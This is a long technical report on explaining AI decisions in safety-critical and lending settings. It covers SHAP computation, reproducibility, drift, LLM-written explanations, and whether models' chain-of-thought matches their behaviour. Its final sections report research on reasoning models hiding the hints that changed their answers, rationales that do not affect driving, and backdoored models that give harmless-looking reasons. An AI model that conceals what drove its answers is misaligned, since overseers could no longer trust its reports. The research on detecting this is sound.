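The first half of this example uses an explanation well, since it led the team to a specific hazard. The second half is weaker because a more balanced SHAP chart doesn't show that the new model catches more of the patients the old one missed. Only a test on such patients would show that, and the safety case should include the result.

Gigiu describes explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive", to be used alongside tests of performance, bias and safety. In the same discussion, Gigiu also calls them "core safety evidence rather than supplementary material", which is hard to reconcile with the first claim.

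An invented calculation shows how little corroboration a poor method provides. Suppose 10% of models like this one contain a certain fault, and an explanation method raises a warning for 55% of the faulty models and 45% of the sound ones. If it raises no warning, the chance of a fault is

(0.10 × 0.45) / (0.10 × 0.45 + 0.90 × 0.55) ≈ 8.3%

A clean result from this method lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to 8.3%. If the method caught 90% of faulty models and wrongly flagged only 10% of sound ones, a clean result would lower it to 1.2%. A safety case that cites an explanation should therefore also report how often the method finds faults that engineers have planted, because an assessor needs that figure to judge how much evidence the explanation adds.

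### Why not just test the model?

Some critics think regulators should care much less about explanations. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has always relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Evidence that patients did better justified the use of both drugs.

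Relying on a convincing mechanism can even be dangerous. Doctors once gave certain drugs to heart-attack patients because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were linked to sudden death. They did not discover the harm until a 1989 trial found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than those on a placebo.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam make the related argument that explanations of single decisions are too unreliable to reassure a doctor or patient. A heat map shows where in an image a model responded, but the doctor has to guess which feature it responded to, and people tend to guess whatever they would have looked for themselves. They recommend thorough validation on varied groups of patients instead, though they accept explanations as a tool for developers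 and auditors.

Requiring explanations can also lead to more deaths if it rules out a more accurate model. Suppose a black-box model detects 92% of cases of a certain cancer and the best interpretable model detects 90%. Among 10,000 patients with the disease, the interpretable model would miss 200 more.

This argument rightly puts performance before explanation, since an explanation can't make up for poor results. EASA also puts confidence in performance first. But the argument depends on tests that resemble real use and are large enough for the risk, and both requirements are often hard to meet in safety-critical systems.

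The size of the test is a matter of arithmetic. If a system runs for n hours without a failure, the most that engineers can conclude with 95% confidence is

failure rate ≤ 3/n per hour, approximately

For large aircraft, the target for catastrophic failures is about one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. In 1993, Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in general. For the less severe failures associated with level C, the target is about one in 100,000 hours, which 100 aircraft could demonstrate in about four months. EASA's initial cap therefore roughly limits AI to uses where testing can provide most of the evidence of safety.

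The bound also holds only if future conditions resemble those in the test. A model's accuracy may change when a hospital buys a new scanner, while the human biology a drug acts on stays much the same. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, note that learned models tend to fit common conditions well and miss rare ones, such as structural failures, because the training data contain few examples of them. They argue that people can predict behaviour in new conditions only by identifying the underlying mechanism. They also warn that some explanations create a false sense of understanding.

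Testing can miss problems like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia project, which improved the model's scores on past patients' records. A controlled trial of the model in use, which would be necessary under London's argument, might have revealed the problem, but possibly only after asthmatic patients had been harmed. Reading a rule list revealed it without harming patients.

Shakhovska and colleagues proved that more tests of the same kind can miss a dangerous fault, so an explanation is most valuable here as a source of new kinds of tests. If an explanation prompts an engineer to run a test with the flood sensor switched on, the result belongs in the safety case and remains valid even if the explanation was only partly right.

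Someone who distrusts explanations could instead restrict the system to the conditions tested and monitor whether it stays within them, as EXP-05 requires. That would catch the flood sensor's first reading of 1. New combinations of familiar readings are harder to catch. In the plant where the valve always opened at high pressure, a stuck valve produces two readings that are each normal on their own. A monitor that checks each sensor's range would miss the stuck valve. The monitor has to check how readings occur together, and with hundreds of sensors, somebody has to decide which combinations matter.

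## Can explanations be produced automatically for every decision?

A bank or plant that wants to explain every decision needs software that produces, checks and stores explanations without an engineer's help. The first obstacle is the amount of computing this requires.

### What one explanation costs

An exact Shapley calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the features. The alarm model's three signs have eight subsets, but 30 features have about 1.07 billion, so most general-purpose software uses only a sample of the subsets. Suppose it draws 2,000 subsets and fills in the absent features from 100 background records (stored cases that serve as the baseline). Explaining one decision then takes 2,000 × 100 = 200,000 runs of the model. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would need 200 million more runs a second to explain them all.

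Even a model with few features can be slow to explain. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that explaining 9,000 credit cases with ten features each took about 24 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), or 9.6 seconds per case. At that speed, explaining 1,000 decisions a second would take about 9,600 GPUs.

### Faster calculations for tree models

TreeSHAP avoids running the model on every subset by using the structure of decision trees. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether a case reaches it, so the program can work through the leaves one by one. Its running time grows in proportion to

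decisions × trees × leaves per tree × depth²

For 500 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of six, the formula gives about 1.2 million steps per decision. Sampling with 200,000 runs would take about 600 million steps, since each run passes through six tests in each of the 500 trees. The comparison is rough because the formula ignores constant factors.

TreeSHAP works only on trees. Its most popular version estimates the effect of an absent feature using counts of training examples stored in each tree, rather than background records. As a result, two trees that always give the same output can get different explanations.

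Computing time also varies greatly between tree models. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) trained three kinds of tree model to detect attacks on networks of household and industrial devices, then timed them on 5,000 cases.

| Model | Time to predict | Time to explain | Explanations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.0004 s | 5.6 s | 886 |
| Random forest | 0.025 s | 701 s | 7 |
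| XGBoost | 0.004 s | 1.5 s | 3,399 |

The three models detected attacks about equally well, so an engineer who compared only their accuracy would not notice that one takes 476 times as long to explain as another. The speeds in the table are for large batches. Explaining a single XGBoost decision took 3.3 milliseconds, so a system that has to explain each decision as it arrives could produce only about 300 explanations a second.

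GPUs help because they can process many paths at once. Mitchell, Frank and Holmes (2020), in *GPUTreeShap*, reported speeds up to 19 times those of a pair of 20-core processors. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, went further by changing the calculation. Suppose each of the other features is present with probability p, and let Bᵢ(p) be the average change in output when feature i joins them. Then

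φᵢ = ∫₀¹ Bᵢ(p) dp

For pressure in the alarm model, with an all-zero baseline, B(p) is 0.3 + 0.3p, because the temperature sign is present with probability p. The Shapley value is the average of B(p) from p = 0 to p = 1, which is 0.45. For a tree of any depth, eight well-chosen values of p are enough to calculate this average as precisely as the software can store it.

This made explanations up to 10.6 times faster on an ordinary processor and up to 7 times faster on a GPU. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports a method that was even faster in 17 of 18 GPU tests. Explaining every decision is therefore already practical for tree models of moderate size.

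### Trained explainers

Neural networks have no such shortcut, but a second network can learn to predict the scores. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) did this in *FastSHAP*. Their training program repeatedly picks a random case x and a random subset S, runs the model with only those features known, and adjusts the explainer to reduce

(v(S) − v(∅) − Σᵢ φᵢ(x))²

where the sum covers the features in S. The explainer thus learns scores that add up to the right change in output for as many subsets as possible, and nobody has to calculate true Shapley values for it to copy. After training, it explains a case in a single pass. On three datasets, Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per case to be as accurate.

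A learned explainer is a second black box, which can make its own mistakes and needs retraining when the first model changes. Some of its mistakes are hard to notice. When scores don't add up to the change in output, FastSHAP can correct them by sharing the difference equally among all features. Suppose an explainer for the alarm model gives pressure 0.25, temperature 0.15 and the valve 0.1. These scores fall 0.3 short of the required 0.8, so each gets another 0.1. They now add up and are closer to the true values overall, but the valve has 0.2 when it should have 0.

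*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) includes a restaurant review that a language model classified as negative. A trained explainer missed the phrase "not amazing" and highlighted "Better than" as a reason for the negative label.

A newer approach trains the predictive model itself to output Shapley values. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, on six datasets, such a model took an average of 0.04 seconds and Kernel SHAP took 46 seconds. Their scores had an average rank correlation of 0.96. When training did not reward correct Shapley values, the same design reached only 0.70, so built-in explanations can be poor.

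### Explaining fewer decisions

The simplest way to reduce the work is to explain only the alarms. In Tolay's test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases, this roughly halved the work, but it left every missed attack unexplained, because a missed attack raises no alarm. Also explaining cases with an attack probability of 40% to 60% helped little, because the models had given many of the missed attacks a lower probability.

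To cover about 95% of XGBoost's missed attacks, Tolay had to explain every case with an attack probability above 0.65%. Skipping the rest saved 23% of the work in the balanced test and under 3% on the original data, which consisted mostly of attacks. The saving would be larger in a network with few attacks, but it could never exceed about 47%, because Tolay's figures imply that the rule also selects about 53% of harmless cases.

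A system can also reuse explanations. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026) explains why a data centre's anomaly score has changed since the previous reading. The program calculates a new explanation when the score departs from its recent average, when the inputs drift or when the last explanation gets too old. Otherwise it shows the last one, labelled as cached. On simulated temperature readings, 8% of decisions triggered a new explanation, and the average time per decision fell from 62.6 to 9.8 milliseconds.

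The simulated readings arrived ten seconds apart, so one GPU could have explained every reading from about 160 such streams. Caching would raise that to about 1,000, which matters only to a large operator. Caching also leaves some events without an explanation of their own. On one of two public datasets, the program produced a new explanation during only 75% of events, compared with 53% for refreshing at fixed intervals. An operator who overlooks the label on a reused explanation could also mistake an old reason for the current one.

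The approach that takes the least computation is to log the inputs and explain a decision only when somebody asks. If each decision uses 30 readings of eight bytes each, 1,000 decisions a second produce about 21 gigabytes a day, which is little for a modern storage system. This doesn't help an operator who needs a reason immediately. Also, nobody may notice a gap in the log until an investigator needs the missing data. A program that replays a few logged decisions each day and compares the new outputs with the recorded ones would reveal most gaps early.

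Nobody could read 86 million explanations a day. If a model's decisions also take a lot of computation to explain, a sensible approach is to log every decision, explain alarms as they happen, and later explain a random sample along with any disputed or missed cases.

### Getting the same explanation twice

An explanation calculated from a log is useful only if it matches the one the software would have produced at the time. For the two to match, several things have to stay fixed, as the alarm model shows.

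| What to fix | Effect of a change on the alarm's explanation |
|---|---|
| Model version | A new formula can give new scores |
| Preprocessing | If "high pressure" starts at 9 bar instead of 8, a reading of 8.5 no longer counts as high |
| Alarm threshold | At 0.35 instead of 0.5, removing the temperature sign no longer silences the alarm |
| Baseline data | Pressure scores 0.45 against an all-zero baseline but 0.2625 against the plant's records |
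| Random seed | If the program samples one order, pressure and temperature get 0.3 and 0.5, or 0.6 and 0.2 |
| Explainer software and settings | A new algorithm or sample size can change the scores |

Software updates can change explanations without users noticing. Wettenstein and colleagues' method replaces TreeSHAP in the XGBoost release after version 3.2.0, and users call it with the same command. The two methods should normally agree, but TreeSHAP became numerically unstable in trees more than 32 levels deep. An investigator who uses the new version to rerun an old explanation of a model with trees that deep may get different scores.

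Random sampling can change even the main reason an explanation gives for a decision. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on the same model and the same refused loan application. One run gave the amount of credit, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons, while another gave savings, the applicant's checking account and credit history. On a larger credit dataset, two runs on the same case disagreed about the top feature 43% of the time for one neural network. The top feature was much steadier on two smaller datasets, where it ranked first in about 96% of runs.

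Fixing the random seed makes the software repeat the same explanation, but doesn't make it more accurate. The setting also may not work. Hwang and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP's seed for choosing subsets had no effect when the program sampled them. Engineers should therefore run the explainer twice with the same seed and compare the results. The log should also contain any explanation that a customer or operator has already seen, exactly as they saw it.

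Replacing the background records with a few typical cases made the scores much steadier, but the top three features often differed from those found using all the training data. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary. Five runs take five times as much computation, which is more practical for disputed cases than for every decision.

### New reasons after a routine update

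Companies retrain models regularly to keep up with new data. Suppose a retrained alarm model computes

score = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.3ab

It still sounds the alarm only when pressure and temperature are both high, and its score in that case is still 0.9. But the Shapley values are now 0.35 for pressure and 0.45 for temperature, so the main reason has changed from pressure to temperature even though every decision is the same.

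Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, measured this effect in neural networks. They retrained networks after adding slight noise to loan and income data, and after adding newer records to data on life expectancy. The table shows how often explanations from the old and new networks had the same top three features with the same signs.

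| Method | Loans | Life expectancy | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 7% | 18% | 62% |
| LIME | 18% | 27% | 86% |
| Kernel SHAP | 19% | 13% | 65% |
| SmoothGrad | 90% | 91% | 96% |

The income data had only six features, which makes agreement more likely. The old and new networks were similarly accurate, but some individual decisions may have changed, so the table doesn't isolate changes in the reasons. SmoothGrad is stable because it averages over noisy copies of the input, and that stability is not evidence that it is faithful.

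These changes matter to people who act on an explanation. Meyer and colleagues describe an applicant who raises her income after a refusal, but the updated model relies more on her credit score. They found that explanations were more stable when training penalized large weights more strongly, or when it continued from the old network instead of starting again. Before releasing an update, a company can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and compare both the decisions and the main reasons for them.

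### Checking explanations without an answer key

A program can first check that the SHAP scores add up to the change in output. A mismatch usually points to a software error or a comparison with the wrong output. Tolay's first check of XGBoost was invalid because it compared the scores with probabilities, but XGBoost's scores add up in log odds. With the right units, the largest error was about four millionths. A trained explainer that forces its scores to add up will always pass this check, even if the individual scores are wrong.

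A second check is to alter the input slightly and see whether the top features change. Tolay did this for 100 cases, using only alterations that left the decision unchanged and barely affected the model's confidence. The random forest and the single tree typically kept all of their top five features. XGBoost, which was the quickest to explain, had the least stable explanations, typically keeping four of the five.

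*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before use, checks whether the top feature for a patient is among the three most important features overall. This check measures consistency rather than faithfulness, so it could penalise correct explanations of unusual cases. For example, the flood sensor may rightly be the top feature during a plant's first flood, even though it has never mattered before.

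The most direct way to check an explanation is to change a feature and rerun the model. If an explainer gives the valve a Shapley value of 0.2 but opening and closing it never changes the score, the explanation is wrong. The size of the change need not match the Shapley value. A single test can miss a feature that matters only in combination with others.

None of these checks compares an explanation with a known correct answer, because nobody can label pressure's correct share of an alarm the way a person can label a photograph "dog". Pressure has scored 0.6, 0.45, 0.2625 and 0.125 for the same alarm, and each figure is correct under its own definition. Once engineers choose a definition, they can test a fast approximation against a slow, accurate calculation, as Jethani and colleagues did. This doesn't test whether the definition suits the user's question.

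### Drifting scores and failed checks

Software can also record each feature's average score and alert an engineer when it changes. Suppose high pressure and high temperature each occur half the time, independently. With an all-zero baseline, the alarm model's average scores are 0.19 for pressure and 0.14 for temperature. If a hot summer raises the share of high temperatures to 80%, the averages become 0.21 and 0.22. Temperature now ranks first, although the model has not changed and nothing is broken.

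When an alert shows that explanation scores have shifted, an engineer can look for the cause by rerunning the explainer on a fixed set of stored cases. If the scores for those cases have changed by more than the usual sampling variation, the model, baseline or software must have changed. Otherwise, the shift came from the new inputs. While the model and explainer stay fixed, monitoring the scores is mainly a way to detect changes in the inputs, with more weight given to those the model uses more. That could save work in a plant with hundreds of sensors, but engineers would still need to check the sensors themselves.

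The right response to a failed check depends on the decision. An alarm should sound anyway, because a bad explanation doesn't show that the alarm is false. The display can tell the operator that no reason is available. A lender that must give reasons for a refusal should hold the letter until someone has checked the reasons.

If there is time, the software can try a slower method. Monteiro Paes and colleagues train several explainers with different random seeds and treat disagreement between them as a warning. For doubtful cases, their program combines the trained explainer's scores with scores from sampling. In the restaurant review, this reduced the error from 0.31 to 0.07. The software shouldn't rerun the same method until an explanation passes a check, because a wrong explanation could pass by chance.

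### What engineers have built

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt et al., 2020) drew on interviews with organisations that used these methods. It found that explanations of single decisions served mostly as debugging tools for the organisations' own engineers, as *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang et al., 2026) notes. Speed and logging mattered less because an engineer can wait a minute for a chart.

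Live systems have stricter time limits. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) analyses a fraud-detection system that has 200 milliseconds for the whole decision, and excludes rule extraction as too slow. XGBoost's 3.3 milliseconds per explanation would fit easily. Tolay's random forest took 126 milliseconds for a single case, which would use most of the limit, and the 9.6 seconds in Hwang and colleagues' experiment is 48 times the limit.

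*ShaTS* (2025) used industrial data with a reading every second and found that Kernel SHAP often took more than a second. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) left causal Shapley values out of its comparison partly because they were too slow for risk systems that must respond within milliseconds. A company may therefore use one definition of Shapley values because it is fast to compute, even if another would suit its users better.

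Most of these timings come from test machines and stored or simulated data. Tolay did not test on the small devices that would run such a detector, and Rajkumar and colleagues left the anomaly detector and the display out of their timings. A plant would have to measure the whole delay, from sensor to screen, on its own equipment.

Labarta and colleagues' X-SYS is a general design for systems that let users explore explanations. It has five parts:

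- *User interface services* display explanations and pass on the user's requests.
- *Explanation services* calculate the explanations.
- *Model services* run a stated version of the model.
- *Data services* store inputs, baselines and past explanations with their versions.
- *Orchestration and governance* directs requests, controls access and keeps the audit log.

Separating the parts lets engineers replace an explanation method without rebuilding the display. Each request also includes the model's name, which makes the result easier to trace later. The system does its slowest work in advance so that it can respond within about a second, because a longer wait interrupts a user's thinking.

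The researchers applied the design to SemanticLens, a tool for examining image models. It calculates in advance what each part of a network responds to, so a user's search only looks up the results. In one example, a network misclassified a photograph of a melanoma that had the word "regular" written on it. The user found a component that responded to text, switched it off and got the correct diagnosis.

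The system can prepare results about the network's components in advance because the components stay the same until the next update. It must still calculate scores that depend on a new patient's scan or new plant readings when the data arrives. Labarta and colleagues have built only one system to this design and haven't measured its speed under realistic load.

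## Can a language model write the explanation?

Software can calculate SHAP scores for every decision, but few operators or loan applicants can use a score like "pressure: +0.45". A large language model (LLM) can turn such scores into sentences. An LLM can also make the decision itself and write out its reasons. The two kinds of explanation read alike but need different checks. Software can compare sentences based on SHAP scores with the scores themselves, but there is no original against which to check an LLM's explanation of its own decision.

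### Turning scores into sentences

In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) built an early system for turning SHAP scores into prose. They gave GPT-4o each feature's name, value and SHAP score, a line about what the model predicts, and sometimes a few sample texts. For a house-price model, GPT-4o might write that 2,090 square feet of living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400. They then used a separate prompt to have GPT-4o grade the text for accuracy, completeness, style and length. Writing and grading one text cost about 0.4 cents.

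With the simplest prompt and no samples, the explanations got full marks for accuracy and completeness but were too long and in the wrong style. Adding one hand-written sample fixed the style but lowered the average accuracy mark from 4 to 3.3 out of 4. The grader marked down correct explanations about poisonous mushrooms, and an early version of it often missed a wrong direction if the numbers were right.

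Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, used a more exact check. An LLM reads the finished text without seeing the scores and records each feature's rank, direction and value. Ordinary code then compares these with the originals:

accuracy = correct items / items found in the text

The check flagged all 60 texts that the researchers had generated from scrambled scores, and wrongly flagged only one of 53 correct texts.

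The researchers also reversed the direction of the scores, so that scoring goals seemed to reduce a football team's chance of an award. In 15% to 31% of cases, the LLMs restored the original direction in their explanations. This is a serious weakness because an explanation is most valuable when the model has learned something strange. If a pneumonia model treats asthma as a sign of low risk, an LLM might hide the fault by telling the doctor that asthma raised the risk.

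### How often the sentences are wrong

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five LLMs explain 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, jobs and education. Each explanation had to cover the three features with the largest SHAP scores.

| LLM | Right direction | Right rank | Top features left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 0.1% |
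| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% | 0.4% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% | 3.0% |

At these rates, 100 letters from Claude Sonnet 4.6 would contain about four wrong directions, and 100 from GPT-4o mini more than 80.

In 86% of these direction errors, the text presented a favourable feature as a reason for the refusal. For example, the loan model treated a "critical" credit history as favourable, which is counterintuitive, and LLMs often described it as unfavourable. Sometimes all three features favoured the person, so the scores contained no reason for the decision. In these cases, two of the LLMs invented a reason, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

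Such errors can affect some groups more than others. GPT-4o mini reversed the effect of having one to five years' work experience in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the model gave the right direction for the most important feature to only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no such gap in accuracy, but it told 38% of non-white law-school applicants that race had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% of white applicants. This disclaimer left less room within the 250-word limit to explain the decision.

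None of these five LLMs is among today's strongest, and newer ones of moderate size may do better. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 31B on predictions of diabetes and stroke. With a single plain prompt, the models gave the right direction for 97% to 100% of features, depending on how the researchers extracted it from the text, but medical scores may contain fewer surprises than the loan data. The quality of these smaller models matters because a bank or hospital can run one on its own computers and keep personal data in-house.

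### Checking the text before anyone reads it

An LLM's explanation needs to be checked even when the LLM has been given careful instructions. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a small LLM, Phi-2, only the four main factors in a credit decision and told it to describe how they changed the risk. In the case they audited, the text reversed the direction of three of the four effects.

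One way to catch errors in LLM-written explanations is to have another LLM approve or reject each text. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis et al., 2026) tested this with text based on five explanation methods, including SHAP and heat maps. Without checking, between 22% and 41% of texts contained an error, depending on which LLM wrote them. The best checker judged 95.2% of texts correctly. The published figures imply that it let through about 27 of 209 faulty texts and rejected about 18 of 731 good ones. Faulty texts would therefore fall from 22% to under 4% of those that reach the user.

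A program can also send errors back to the language model for correction. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) started with 100 texts, the worst of four batches, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 revise them after an automatic check of ranks, directions and values. The number of texts with errors fell from 30 to 3. Designs that added a request for smoother prose made the ranking of features less accurate on four of the five data sets.

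The design closest to a plant alarm comes from Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*. Conventional software decides whether an odd reading comes from the process, a faulty instrument or corrupted data, or leaves the cause undetermined. The LLM only explains that decision. The operator sees its text if it passes six mechanical rules:

- The reply has the required format.
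- It names the cause that the software chose.
- Every number in it occurs in the evidence.
- The check it recommends suits the cause.
- It does not assert another cause.
- It has at most 80 words.

If the language model's text fails a check, the operator gets a fixed template instead. In simulated incidents, 1,296 of 1,300 texts passed the check. When the language model's server failed, the template appeared within 10.3 seconds.

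A text can pass the rules and still be unfaithful or not useful. Klymenko rated 50 accepted texts and judged 46 faithful to the evidence. Two texts said a sensor had been stuck for 40 seconds, when that was the time the software needed to reach its decision. They passed the rule because the number was in the evidence. The smallest LLM answered in about a quarter of a second but cited a measurement in only 14% of its texts. The largest cited one in 65% but took about 15 seconds, which may be too slow for an urgent alarm.

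The software had chosen the wrong cause in 26 of the 260 incidents, and every accepted text for those incidents explained the wrong cause as if it were right. Letting the LLMs choose the cause would have been worse, because they were right in only 47% to 59% of incidents when given the same evidence, compared with 90% for the software.

### How a correct score becomes a false claim

Even a text that gets every rank, direction and value right can mislead. With an all-zero baseline, the alarm model's Shapley values are 0.45 for pressure and 0.35 for temperature. An LLM could turn them into any of these sentences:

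| Sentence | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| "Compared with no signs present, SHAP credits high pressure with 0.45 of the 0.8 rise in the score." | Yes |
| "Returning the pressure to normal will lower the score by 0.45." | No, it will fall by 0.6 |
| "High pressure overheated the vessel and set off the alarm." | The scores can't show what heated the vessel |

All three name pressure as the main factor and give it the right direction, so they would pass a check of ranks, directions and values. Conditional SHAP allows a worse mistake, because it can credit the valve, which the model never uses. An LLM could report that as "The open valve contributed to the alarm." An operator who then closed the valve would see the score stay at 0.9.

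People make this mistake too. Sarpong and Commey found published papers that treat a feature's score as the amount the prediction would change if the feature rose by one unit. An LLM can repeat the error in every letter or alarm message it writes.

*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) argues that a good explanation should describe causes and effects, because a list of contributions does not explain why a prediction occurred. But SHAP scores contain no information about causes in the plant, so the LLM has to supply those causes from general knowledge. Musicco and colleagues take the safer approach of having a reviewing LLM reject causal and diagnostic claims.

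Invented causes are hard to detect automatically. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried using another language model to measure how improbable each added reason was. This worked for 42 of 47 reasons that they had made less sensible by hand. It was unreliable for texts written from reversed scores, probably because the LLM that wrote them had made the false reasons sound plausible.

Making an explanation more fluent can also remove information from it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured how much an explanation of one answer helped GPT-5 mini predict another LLM's answer to a new question about the same passage. The table shows the gain in percentage points when the LLM was Llama 3 8B.

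| Explanation | Gain in correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Fixed template quoting the most influential sentence | 16.9 |
| Attribution rewritten by an LLM | 1.7 |
| Llama's reasons, written after its answer | 3.2 |
| Llama's step-by-step reasoning, written before its answer | 24.0 |

The step-by-step reasoning helped most, but that does not show that it revealed how Llama worked, because it also improved predictions of other LLMs' answers, by 18.2 points on average. Much of the benefit seems to come from information about the passage that any capable reader could use.

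### Do a model's stated reasons match its behaviour?

Today's reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These steps can affect the answer because the model takes them as input as it continues, but they may not include everything that influenced the answer. In Steerling-8B, by contrast, each named concept's contribution to each word can be calculated exactly.

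The most common test plants an influence that the researchers control:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as "A professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to C.
4. Count how many of the written explanations mention the hint's influence.

Suppose a plant uses an LLM to advise on alarms, and an engineer adds "The supervisor thinks this is a false alarm" to the shift log. The advice changes from "shut down" to "continue", but the stated reasons include only normal vibration readings. An operator who checked those readings would find them correct and not realize that the engineer's note had changed the advice.

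Turpin and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer to each was option A. Hints like this lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks, and the models' explanations gave reasons for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the hint.

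Models trained to reason at length did better, but they still usually failed to mention what had changed their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested these models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded choosing a wrong answer indicated by a hint. The models learned to use the hint in over 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned it in under 2%.

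The result depends heavily on the hint. Chua and Evans (2025) tested R1 with hints such as a professor's opinion and found that it described the hints' influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that faithfulness also varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning. Newer models have replaced these models, so a buyer should test the one it plans to use, with hints that resemble the influences it worries about.

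Some tests don't use hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that justify the same answer to logically opposite questions. If a model answers "yes" to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", at least one of its arguments is a rationalisation or a mistake. Reasoning models again did better than others, but were still not entirely faithful. Researchers can also cut the reasoning short or insert an error. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the part they removed or changed.

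A changed answer is harder to interpret, because it does not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful (*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, 2026). An explanation that mentions the hint may also be unfaithful, because it may omit other influences.

A correct answer does not show that the model's stated reasons led to it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested LLMs on 150 medical exam questions and found that the concepts the models cited often had less effect on correct answers than on wrong ones. A hospital that checks only whether the advice is accurate would not detect unreliable explanations.

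### Cars that give reasons

Some experimental driving systems use one model to interpret the camera images, write a short rationale and plan the car's path. A log of these rationales looks like a record of why the car acted as it did, which investigators lacked after the crash in Tempe.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested whether the rationale affects the driving in two models, Alpamayo 1.5 and OpenREAD. The researchers kept the scene the same and replaced the rationale with contradictory ones that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. Both models planned nearly identical paths each time, as long as they had the camera images or the car's recent motion. Removing the rationale also made little difference. The paper therefore calls the reasoning "functionally decorative". An investigator who read "braking for a pedestrian" in such a log could not tell from it why the car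 braked.

Another test changes the scene instead. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object that the rationale cites, such as a pedestrian, and has the model produce a new rationale and path. If the new rationale no longer mentions the pedestrian but the path stays the same, the pedestrian was not the reason for the path. If the path changes, the pedestrian affected it, although the model may have responded directly to the image without using the text.

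A car can also compare the rationale with the planned path as it drives, a check that *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies. This could catch a model that writes "slowing down" while planning to accelerate. The check cannot show that the rationale caused the path, and it may miss deliberate sabotage. The paper cites work in which tampered models acted on a hidden trigger while writing harmless-looking reasons.

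Speed is also an obstacle. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving, so some designs move the reasoning into the network's internal numbers. The car can then make decisions faster, but investigators have no written reasoning to examine.

### Using the text as evidence

Text that an LLM writes from attribution scores, such as SHAP values, can serve as a summary once software has checked it against those scores. However well worded, it is only as faithful as the scores are. For alarms and refusal letters, a fixed template is the safer default, and an LLM's version should replace it only after passing these checks.

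An investigator can treat a model's stated reasons as leads and test them by changing the cited factor and rerunning the model, as a bank can do to check the reasons in a loan refusal letter. An LLM's answers can vary between runs, so the investigator may need to repeat the test several times.

The absence of a reason is much weaker evidence. Suppose 10% of a model's decisions depend on a forbidden factor such as the applicant's postcode. If the written reasons mention it in 25% of those decisions, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hints, and never in the others, then the chance that postcode affected a decision whose reasons don't mention it is

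(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

Reading the reasons has lowered the chance only from 10% to 7.7%. Changing the postcode and rerunning the model tests the point directly.
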